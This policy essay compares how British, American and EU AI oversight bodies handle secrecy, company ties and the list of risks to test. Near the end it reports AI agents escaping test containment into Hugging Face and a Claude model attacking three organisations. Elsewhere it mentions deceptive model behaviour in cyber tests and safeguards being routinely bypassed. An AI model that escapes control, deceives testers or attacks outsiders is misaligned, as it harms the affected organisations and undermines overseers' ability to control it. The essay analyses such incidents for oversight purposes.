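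Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) states that the institute can't disclose the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. The agenda leaves out the institute's work on "dual-use science", which covers scientific abilities that could serve both medicine and weapons. Reviewers with clearances can still check such work, but there are fewer of them than outside reviewers, and they may share the assumptions of the people they check. Outside scrutiny is therefore weakest on some of the subjects where an error could do the most harm.

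This rule has exceptions. In October 2026 the institute published two studies of biological AI models. One examined whether developers can make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data, and the other examined whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from a published description.

The institute's agenda names three main ways for its research to have an effect: informing governments and security partners, shaping international standards, and helping companies fix their models. It doesn't list informing the public, although the institute publishes a good deal. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, promised to share its thinking "where possible", according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). A security officer may be satisfied once a minister has read a finding, but a safety researcher who joined to warn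 the world may not be. If the finding isn't published, neither can point to public reaction as a sign that the minister took it seriously.

### What secrecy buys

Testers need to know what attackers want. For its work on criminal misuse, the institute and its government partners wrote a set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. Researchers reworded the requests to make a much larger set, gave them to a range of models, and used another AI model to grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The project combined officials' knowledge of which crimes mattered with researchers' ability to test thousands of answers. It tested only single written questions, so it could not show what a criminal might get from a long conversation.

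The cyber team similarly plans attack scenarios with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and identifies the skills an AI model would need for each one. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated evaluations. Teams of hackers and AI specialists then probed the models further, because automated tests often underestimated what a skilled attacker could get the models to do.

Ministers also fund security. In the 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute as part of a national security package, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That is nearly twice the institute's yearly funding, although the government may spread it over several years. But ministers seem to be funding the institute's security purpose more than its secrecy, and an institute could have that purpose while keeping fewer secrets.

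### The British change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

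The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said security had been its focus from the start.

Kyle (2025) set out his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to deal with them. Other parts of his department were already working on bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. He also wrote that the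 danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so he had not dropped the safety researchers' main concern.

Dividing the work between several bodies is reasonable, but the institute can test models before their release, and nothing in Kyle's letter suggests that the people working on bias could do the same. The government has since broken up Kyle's department, so it is harder to tell who is now responsible for bias.

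Critics objected to the change for different reasons. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, thought the government was turning away from "safety" towards "national security", as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, argued that using frontier models in defence itself threatened national security, because the models have security flaws and an enemy could extract sensitive training data.

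Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these flaws, but she feared that officials would use the word "security" to justify superficial tests and then approve systems that weren't ready. She wanted independent evaluation, separate from industry partnerships. She was worried about what Britain might do with AI, which Kyle's reasons do not address because he was mainly worried about what criminals and hostile states might do with it.

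There is no public evidence that the institute has approved a military system, and Ilott and Leung wrote that it never endorses any model as safe. Kyle described its work with the defence laboratory as an assessment of models' scientific abilities. But the government would probably keep the results of any test of a military system secret, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring.

### Did the other work shrink?

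The AI Security Institute kept studying both alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and the effects of AI on society. Two of the six risk areas in its May 2025 agenda are social. One is AI that manipulates or deceives people, and the other is the wider disruption AI may cause. The institute set up a Societal Resilience Team to study such problems. Its examples include chatbots encouraging young people to harm themselves and AI tools undermining learning in schools.

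The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its blog posts up to 26 October 2026, with 25 from before the change of name and 72 from after it. Judging roughly by their titles and summaries, two of the earlier posts and at least seven of the later ones were mainly about social effects, so the share of such posts stayed at about a tenth. At most three of the earlier posts, but at least twelve of the later ones, were about alignment or keeping control of AI systems.

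The later social research included a large study of whether chatbots misinform voters, a pilot study of how much AI speeds up office tasks, and a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The alignment team published its agenda in May 2025. Its members try to sketch an argument that a future system is safe, find the gaps, and turn each into a problem that specialists in another field, such as theoretical computer science, could solve. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen the first 60 projects.

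Blog posts are a poor measure of staff time or money, and the institute may have started some of these studies before February 2025. Also, none of the 18 posts after 8 June 2026 is mainly about social effects. This gap may be temporary, because in those months the institute moved to the Cabinet Office and dealt with a serious incident in its own cyber tests, but it could also be the start of a real decline.

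None of the titles or summaries mentions bias, before or after the change of name. This supports Kyle's claim that the work would stay the same. The announcement may still have had an effect, since a researcher who studies discrimination now knows not to apply. The institute's staff may have become less varied because some people never joined, and outsiders can't count those people.

Loss of control has become a security issue. In October 2026 ministers said they would consider the danger of AI systems evading human oversight as part of a cyber security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and Healey's Budget included £40 million for a separate unit to investigate such incidents. Safety researchers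 and security officials now share a practical problem, though probably more because of the incidents of 2026 than because of the new name.

### The American taskforce

The US institute's turn towards security began under President Biden, when it still had "safety" in its name. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST (2024) presented this as a way to carry out Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which called for a joint approach across government.

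The taskforce brought together the departments of commerce, defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). The Pentagon's AI office also joined (Defense One, *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, 2024). Ten national laboratories joined too, one of which announced its membership in December (PNNL, 2024). The members were to test models for dangers involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, infrastructure and conventional military capabilities (MeriTalk).

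The British institute has brought some security staff inside, while the American taskforce mostly links specialists who stay in their own agencies. The American arrangement suits a small institute like CAISI, because a weapons scientist can keep her clearance, laboratory and secure computers, and CAISI doesn't have to pay her. But people who meet as representatives of different agencies have fewer chances to learn how their colleagues think, and that understanding matters more when they can't share all their evidence.

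TRAINS survived the change of government and the institute's change of name. CAISI still chairs it, although President Trump has since created a separate AI task force under the director of national intelligence. Little is publicly known about which tests TRAINS has run or how its members settle disagreements. One of its goals is to pass findings to security agencies for use in their own missions, which could divide the staff. A test that reveals a dangerous military capability might give a defence agency the idea of using that capability. A researcher who wanted to prevent harm could object to this, while a defence specialist might consider it the best possible use of the result.

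### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. It is a charity, does not have the job of testing frontier models for the government, and had a much broader programme than the UK institute. An earlier government grant of £100 million was for work on health, the environment, and defence and national security, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of the country's research.)

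In July 2025 Kyle wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, and told the charity to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that he also threatened to withdraw the charity's funding if it did not do so.

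In August, staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission. They warned that the institute might collapse, and alleged that its leaders had misused public money and presided over a "toxic internal culture", according to Capital Business' *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* (2025). The leaders admitted that recent months had been "challenging" and agreed within days to do more defence work, Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September. Kyle left his post in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute kept its new direction.

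Others thought the institute was to blame for much of this. UnHerd cited researchers and former staff who complained that the institute had done little for AI in Britain and had failed to prepare the government for major advances. UnHerd also dismissed the complaint as the work of employees whose projects the institute had cut. Employees about to lose their jobs have a motive to complain, but they are also well placed to know how their leaders behaved.

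The defence instruction can't be the whole cause of the trouble, because staff and leaders already distrusted each other before Kyle's letter arrived. In 2024, according to Personnel Today, about 180 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership or its commitment to diversity, after the institute gave four senior posts to men. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that job cuts and cancelled projects had also angered staff.

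The comparison still suggests why the UK institute's change of name caused no known revolt. Its researchers had joined to study extreme risks and could carry on doing so, while some of the Turing's researchers had built careers on subjects that suddenly became lower priorities. People seem able to work under a security purpose if they still have a reason to do the job they accepted. Reorganisation itself can also drive people away, as Hogarth warned about civil servants when the government abolished the science department in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

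The Turing's staff could also complain to an outside regulator, and BBC journalists saw the complaint. Staff at a security body who believe a secret finding is wrong would find this much harder, because they could break the law by showing the evidence to a journalist. A security body therefore needs a trusted internal route for objections even more than an open institution does.

In 2026 a review for UKRI found scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They also wanted it to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, so they evidently thought it could pursue a defence mission while remaining open to outside criticism. By 30 November reviewers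 saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), but such progress is a poor guide to whether the staff trust their leaders again.

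## How do ties to AI companies affect the work?

AI companies, like security officials, may want a finding kept secret, and the British and American institutes depend on the companies whose models they test. The institutes need staff who learned their skills at those companies, and because access is voluntary, they need a company's consent to test its models before release. This dependence could bias the findings, but it also gives officials knowledge they would otherwise lack.

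Recruits from an AI company may know which safeguards its engineers add and where they look for faults. Few career officials or intelligence officers know this. But recruits who hope to return to the company may go easy on it, and those who left in protest may be too harsh, so a person's former employer is a poor guide to which way they might be biased.

The need for consent could influence even a director with no personal ties to the industry. Suppose a director thinks that publishing an embarrassing result would do 10 units of good. She also expects to test ten more of the company's models before release, and thinks each test would do 4 units of good, for a total of 40. If publishing could cause her to lose all of those tests, staying silent would seem better when the chance of losing them is above 10/40, or 25%. If she expected twenty more tests, the threshold would fall to 12.5%, so she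 has more reason to protect the relationship the longer she expects it to last.

A legal right to test the models would remove this reason to stay silent. Even without that right, the risk may be small, because a company that ended the relationship would lose free testing by people who understand real weapons programmes.

### The negotiation over weights and logs

In June 2023 the British government announced that AI companies would give its new taskforce "early or priority access" to their models (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). According to TIME, officials and the companies had agreed on this wording but not on the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what it meant.

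The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. With the weights, testers could have studied a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They might also have run it on secure government computers, where they could safely ask about classified subjects.

The companies refused to hand over their models' weights, which were their most valuable intellectual property and which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from thieves. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They decided that keeping the companies cooperative was more important than winning the argument.

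Some researchers worried about testing models on the companies' own computers, because employees who could watch the tests might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The institute presumably has to trust the companies not to keep logs, because the companies own the servers.

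Going without model weights may have made little difference at first. In January 2025 TIME reported that the institute still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine the weights of frontier models. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, said it would ask again "more intensely" if it needed them. He also said that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". His comments are evidence of pressure on testers, but they don't show that testers softened a result.

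### What the American agreements allow

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research with the companies. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements also support testing in classified settings. NIST describes the evaluations CAISI leads as unclassified, so other agencies may lead the classified ones.

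Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. When an ordinary model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't easily tell whether it could have answered correctly. A version without safeguards lets them measure that ability separately. This access depends on the company's cooperation, and it provides part of what the British negotiators had wanted from the weights.

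NIST's announcement lists what the agreements permit but mentions no prohibitions, so it doesn't show whether a company can delay a publication or remove details it considers confidential. The administration has also refused to release information about its wider testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Contracts with private evaluators give some idea of what companies might ask for. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October 2026. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work, which the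 British had negotiated to prevent.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it asked only for the removal of confidential information, not for approval of full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A government can probably insist on better terms than a private firm that relies on an AI company for its contract.

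### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies before he became chair of the British taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* that he sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He received the June 2023 price for the stakes he sold, whatever they were worth when the sale went through, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including the taskforce's own decisions.

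He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI firm that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. This proved a sensible precaution, because in September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, by then part of Accenture, as its first embedded outside evaluator.

Hogarth must stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest and must not pass inside information to his outside interests. The agreement lets him keep working for Plural, his venture capital firm, if he takes no part in its investment decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. It makes an exception for small, passive holdings through investment funds.

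The agreement covers only the chair. Rules for technical staff matter at least as much, because a researcher who owns shares in a company could influence a result by choosing an easier test. But strict rules can exclude the person who knows most from the work, as happened when Christiano withdrew from CAISI's model evaluations.

Moves from government to AI companies are harder to control. At least three people who helped set up the two governments' testing arrangements later took jobs at Anthropic: Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's former director; Rishi Sunak, who became a senior adviser; and Matt Clifford, who helped build the British taskforce and joined the company in 2026.

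The official advice on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information. The advisers accepted that some of that information might still be useful, but Sunak had confirmed that he would not advise the company on specific British policy matters (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

Clifford at first planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI, alongside his job at Anthropic. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government. He resigned as chair on 7 September 2026, about a week after the committee's chair raised the matter, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The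 Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that nobody has accused him of anything improper, and that both the agency and Anthropic say he kept the two roles separate.

None of this shows that the three favoured Anthropic while in government. The greater concern is the effect on their successors, who can see that a good relationship with a company may lead to a job there. That might make them lenient, although a company might also want to hire someone who had found serious faults in its models.

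### Are the institutes captured?

A public body is "captured" when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Some critics fear that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to technology companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI's official duties might make its staff hesitate to publish a serious fault in an American model, even if no company put pressure on them. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Publishing the fault could strengthen the case for the foreign rules CAISI is supposed to resist.

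Both institutes have nevertheless published findings that a company would not have wanted. In late 2024, when both needed Anthropic's cooperation, they jointly tested a version of its Claude model and reported that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, because Anthropic gave the British institute Mythos in April 2026. Later that year the British institute also disclosed potentially deceptive behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, and named both companies.

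A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release (Hansard). This suggests that close cooperation can make models safer. But the minister gave no figures and did not say how many vulnerabilities the companies left unfixed.

The institute keeps many results private, citing security and companies' intellectual property. It tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, but the public learned of this only when three people told TIME. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks, so in that case, at least, the institute wasn't hiding bad news about Google.

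The White House was responsible for the clearest recent cases of withheld results in the United States. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same report says the White House had CAISI's announcement of the May agreements taken down. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) had reported that the page was gone a week after the announcement.

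OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources and responsibilities. This counts against the idea that the company was behind the silence, but it doesn't prove that CAISI is independent. OpenAI might prefer a civilian tester it already knows to security agencies that could delay its releases.

Publication didn't stop entirely. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after the reported instruction to stop. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April (NIST). Anyone can download both models, so CAISI could test them without the developers' consent. CAISI's duties include assessing foreign AI, which may be enough to explain the choice. But the public may be misled about how the models compare if it reads about the faults of Chinese models while CAISI's results for American ones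 stay private.

British testers briefly lost their early access in September 2026 because of a White House request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from Cairncross's office. Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to some American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" still gave it access to a range of leading models, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

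The companies had good reason to comply with such a request. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that earlier in the year the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its models. British testers' access therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and good relations with a company can't fully protect it.

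An institution can test publicly available products without asking the companies for permission. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, did this covertly in spring 2026 and reported in November that its investigators had got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026)). But such tests come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

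There is only weak evidence that companies have made either institute change a finding. There is stronger evidence that they have limited what the institutes can examine, as they did when they refused to hand over the weights. Unpublished results are the hardest to judge because outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was suppressed or kept secret for a legitimate reason.

A former company engineer may argue against publishing a result because they want to protect the institute's access for the next test, but a safety researcher may suspect them of loyalty to their old employer. An institute could prevent some of these suspicions by deciding before each test what it will publish, what the company may remove and who will settle disputes. Colleagues would then have to argue about publication before they knew which company the result would embarrass.

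## How did the EU handle disagreement between experts on rights and experts on catastrophe?

The European AI Office can legally demand what British and American testers have to request, but a law also has to define which dangers it covers. The European Union's AI Act left much of that to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that tells developers of general-purpose models how to show that they comply. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers therefore became a dispute over the Code's list of risks that leading developers must always assess. In 2024 and 2025, the drafters had to decide whether to include discrimination and invasions of privacy alongside help with biological weapons.

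### The AI Office and its staff

The Office promotes AI as well as regulating it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes six units. One handles regulation and compliance, another handles AI safety, and the other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The staff include lawyers, economists, and policy and technology specialists. Outsiders know little about how the lawyers and the safety unit settle their disagreements.

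In May 2024 the Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, to lead the Office. Kroet (2024) reported that it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80. Recruitment proved difficult. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office had €46.5 million, less than half the UK institute's initial funding, and at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

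By 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The two figures may come from different dates or count different posts. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

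### How outside experts wrote the Code

The Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from outside to write the Code. It selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. The Office organised the process and gave legal advice, as Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) explain in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

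The chairs ran four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald led risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio led technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led governance. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders could take part in the plenary, according to the Commission's announcement, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354.

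The drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The chairs had so little time before the second draft that they warned readers not to assume an unchanged passage was settled, because they might not have reached it yet.

Because the EU put experts in separate groups, a copyright lawyer and a weapons specialist could each finish a chapter without persuading the other. But the three groups on dangerous models divided their work by stage (assessing risks, reducing them and assigning responsibility), so each group dealt with every kind of harm. Experts on discrimination and experts on biological weapons therefore competed to get their concerns onto the same list of "systemic risks", and the other groups' measures relied on that list.

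Whether a risk was on this list mattered because the second draft would have required developers to define an unacceptable level for each systemic risk they identified, explain how they chose that level, and describe the safeguards meant to keep the model below it.

### Four versions of the list

Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* reports that the first draft named six systemic risks, including "large-scale illegal discrimination". The draft also allowed for others, such as risks to public health, according to DLA Piper.

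The second draft divided the risks into a main list and a list of "additional risks for consideration". Discrimination stayed on the main list, and the draft gave the example of a model that passes on illegal patterns to many products built on it. Privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent went on the second list. The chairs wanted the main list to give developers an immediate starting point, and expected to add other risks as these became "more defined and actionable".

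The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also moved discrimination to the optional list. The chairs described their work in general terms as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

The final Code kept the same four compulsory risks but gave rights a firmer place than the third draft had. A developer that signs it must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types of harm, including harm to fundamental rights. The developer then decides which of the risks it finds meet the legal definition of a systemic risk.

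| Version | Main list | Position of rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; manipulation; discrimination | Discrimination on the main list, privacy and abuse images on the secondary list |
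| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; manipulation | All on the optional list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must look for risks to rights, then judge which are systemic |

Suppose a company expects employers to use its new model to sort job applications. Under the second draft, it would have had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Under the third, it could have skipped that assessment. Under the final Code, it must consider the risk, but it might conclude that older and weaker software discriminates in the same way. The risk would then not be specific to advanced models, and the Code would require no further work on it. The company can't use this argument to avoid assessing the risk of biological weapons.

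### What "systemic" means

The legal argument was about the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, alongside harm to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objects that the third draft relied on too narrow a reading of this definition, under which a risk counts only if high-impact capabilities cause it. CDT cites Recital 110 of the Act, which includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among its examples. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their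 own.

The narrow reading has some merit, because a simple hiring program can discriminate without advanced capabilities. The second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, but linked manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion. This difference made discrimination easier to remove once the drafters focused on capabilities.

The same reasoning could also exclude cyberattacks and election manipulation, which people carried out long before advanced AI. Those risks qualify only if "specific" includes old dangers that a more capable model makes much worse. On that reading, discrimination could qualify too, because employers and banks may trust a more capable model with more decisions. The definition doesn't clearly favour either side, and laboratory tests can't settle what it means.

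Supporters of a short list can reply that other rules protect people's rights. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, and European law already prohibited much discrimination. But the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), 16 months after the Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The reply is stronger for abuse images, because a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit images took effect on 2 December 2026.

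### Who decided, and who felt left out

The chairs wrote the list within limits set by others. The European Parliament and the member states had already defined systemic risk in the Act. The AI Office selected the chairs and advised them on the law, and the final text still needed approval from the Commission and the member states. The public record doesn't show whether the chairs or the Office's lawyers first proposed the narrow reading.

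Rights groups seem to have thought the Commission could overrule the chairs. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from several organisations, went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories acknowledged the chairs' efforts but objected to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights and abuse images to voluntary measures in an appendix. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, argued that developers should have to assess serious risks to rights, using a standard method rather than their own discretion.

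Some critics had taken part in the process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy belonged to three of the four working groups, including the one on assessing risks, and still concluded that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" (CAIDP). It could comment throughout, but so could hundreds of others, and the chairs decided which comments to accept.

Developers also had some access that rights groups lacked at first. The second draft described workshops for model providers but none reserved for civil society. In March 2025 the chairs were still planning to invite civil society organisations to additional workshops, according to the European Commission. At least one took place, since BEUC, which represents consumer groups, thanked the chairs for it in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). BEUC also praised the chairs' openness throughout,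 so not every group felt excluded.

The chairs also recorded objections that probably came from companies. The first draft would have required a developer's report to the Office to match the documents the developer used for its own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might make staff get approval before researching a risk. The chairs dropped the requirement and instead asked developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. This change looks sensible, since a rule that discourages people from looking for dangers would defeat its own purpose.

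*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta did not. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks, so the list can't have been its main objection. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act.

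The EU's method produced a finished Code with a recorded reason for many of its changes, and it let people object in public without risking their jobs. It was less successful at settling the boundary between rights and catastrophe. With little extra work, the EU could have assigned one person from each side to write the case for or against including discrimination, and published both with the chairs' decision. The rights groups might still have lost, but they could have seen whether it was because of the law, the evidence or a lack of time.

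### The scientific panel

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 scientists and other experts to advise the Office. They serve in a personal capacity for two years and can alert the Office to systemic risks. Under the final Code, developers are to take account of information from the panel when they look for such risks, so the panel could influence how much attention they give to rights even if the compulsory list does not change.

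Member states had pressed for national quotas on the panel. Each was to have at least one expert, and 48 of the 60 seats were for people from the EU or four neighbouring countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises Voss, doubted that every very small country could supply someone who understood advanced AI. Zenner wanted specialists who had tested models independently, and complained that earlier expert groups had consisted of generalists. Quotas may bring in a wider range of views, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone worries more about discrimination or about loss of control.

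The Commission also created an Advisory Forum for civil society, industry and academia, with a permanent role for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Organised rights groups sit on the forum, while the panel gives scientific advice on the most advanced models. The division isn't complete, because the panel includes people who study AI's effects on society. But the EU may have repeated the arrangement that frustrated rights groups during the drafting.

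The panel's early agenda is slightly wider than the Code's compulsory list. On 23 November 2026, members discussed evaluations, cyber risk, weapons risks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The last topic could include discrimination, depending on how members define it.

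Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the Office's lead scientific adviser in the summer of 2026, more than two years after the Commission announced the Office (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Office got its panel and named him only weeks before it began enforcing the rules.

### The first use of the powers

The Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and it also covered how they complied with copyright law.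 Neither set focused on discrimination, according to Mondaq's description.

Events soon gave the Office more reason to spend time on loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The Office asked both companies for more information, and the scientific panel contributed questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether it had affected the EU. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies must report them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so a legal duty to report is evidently not enough.

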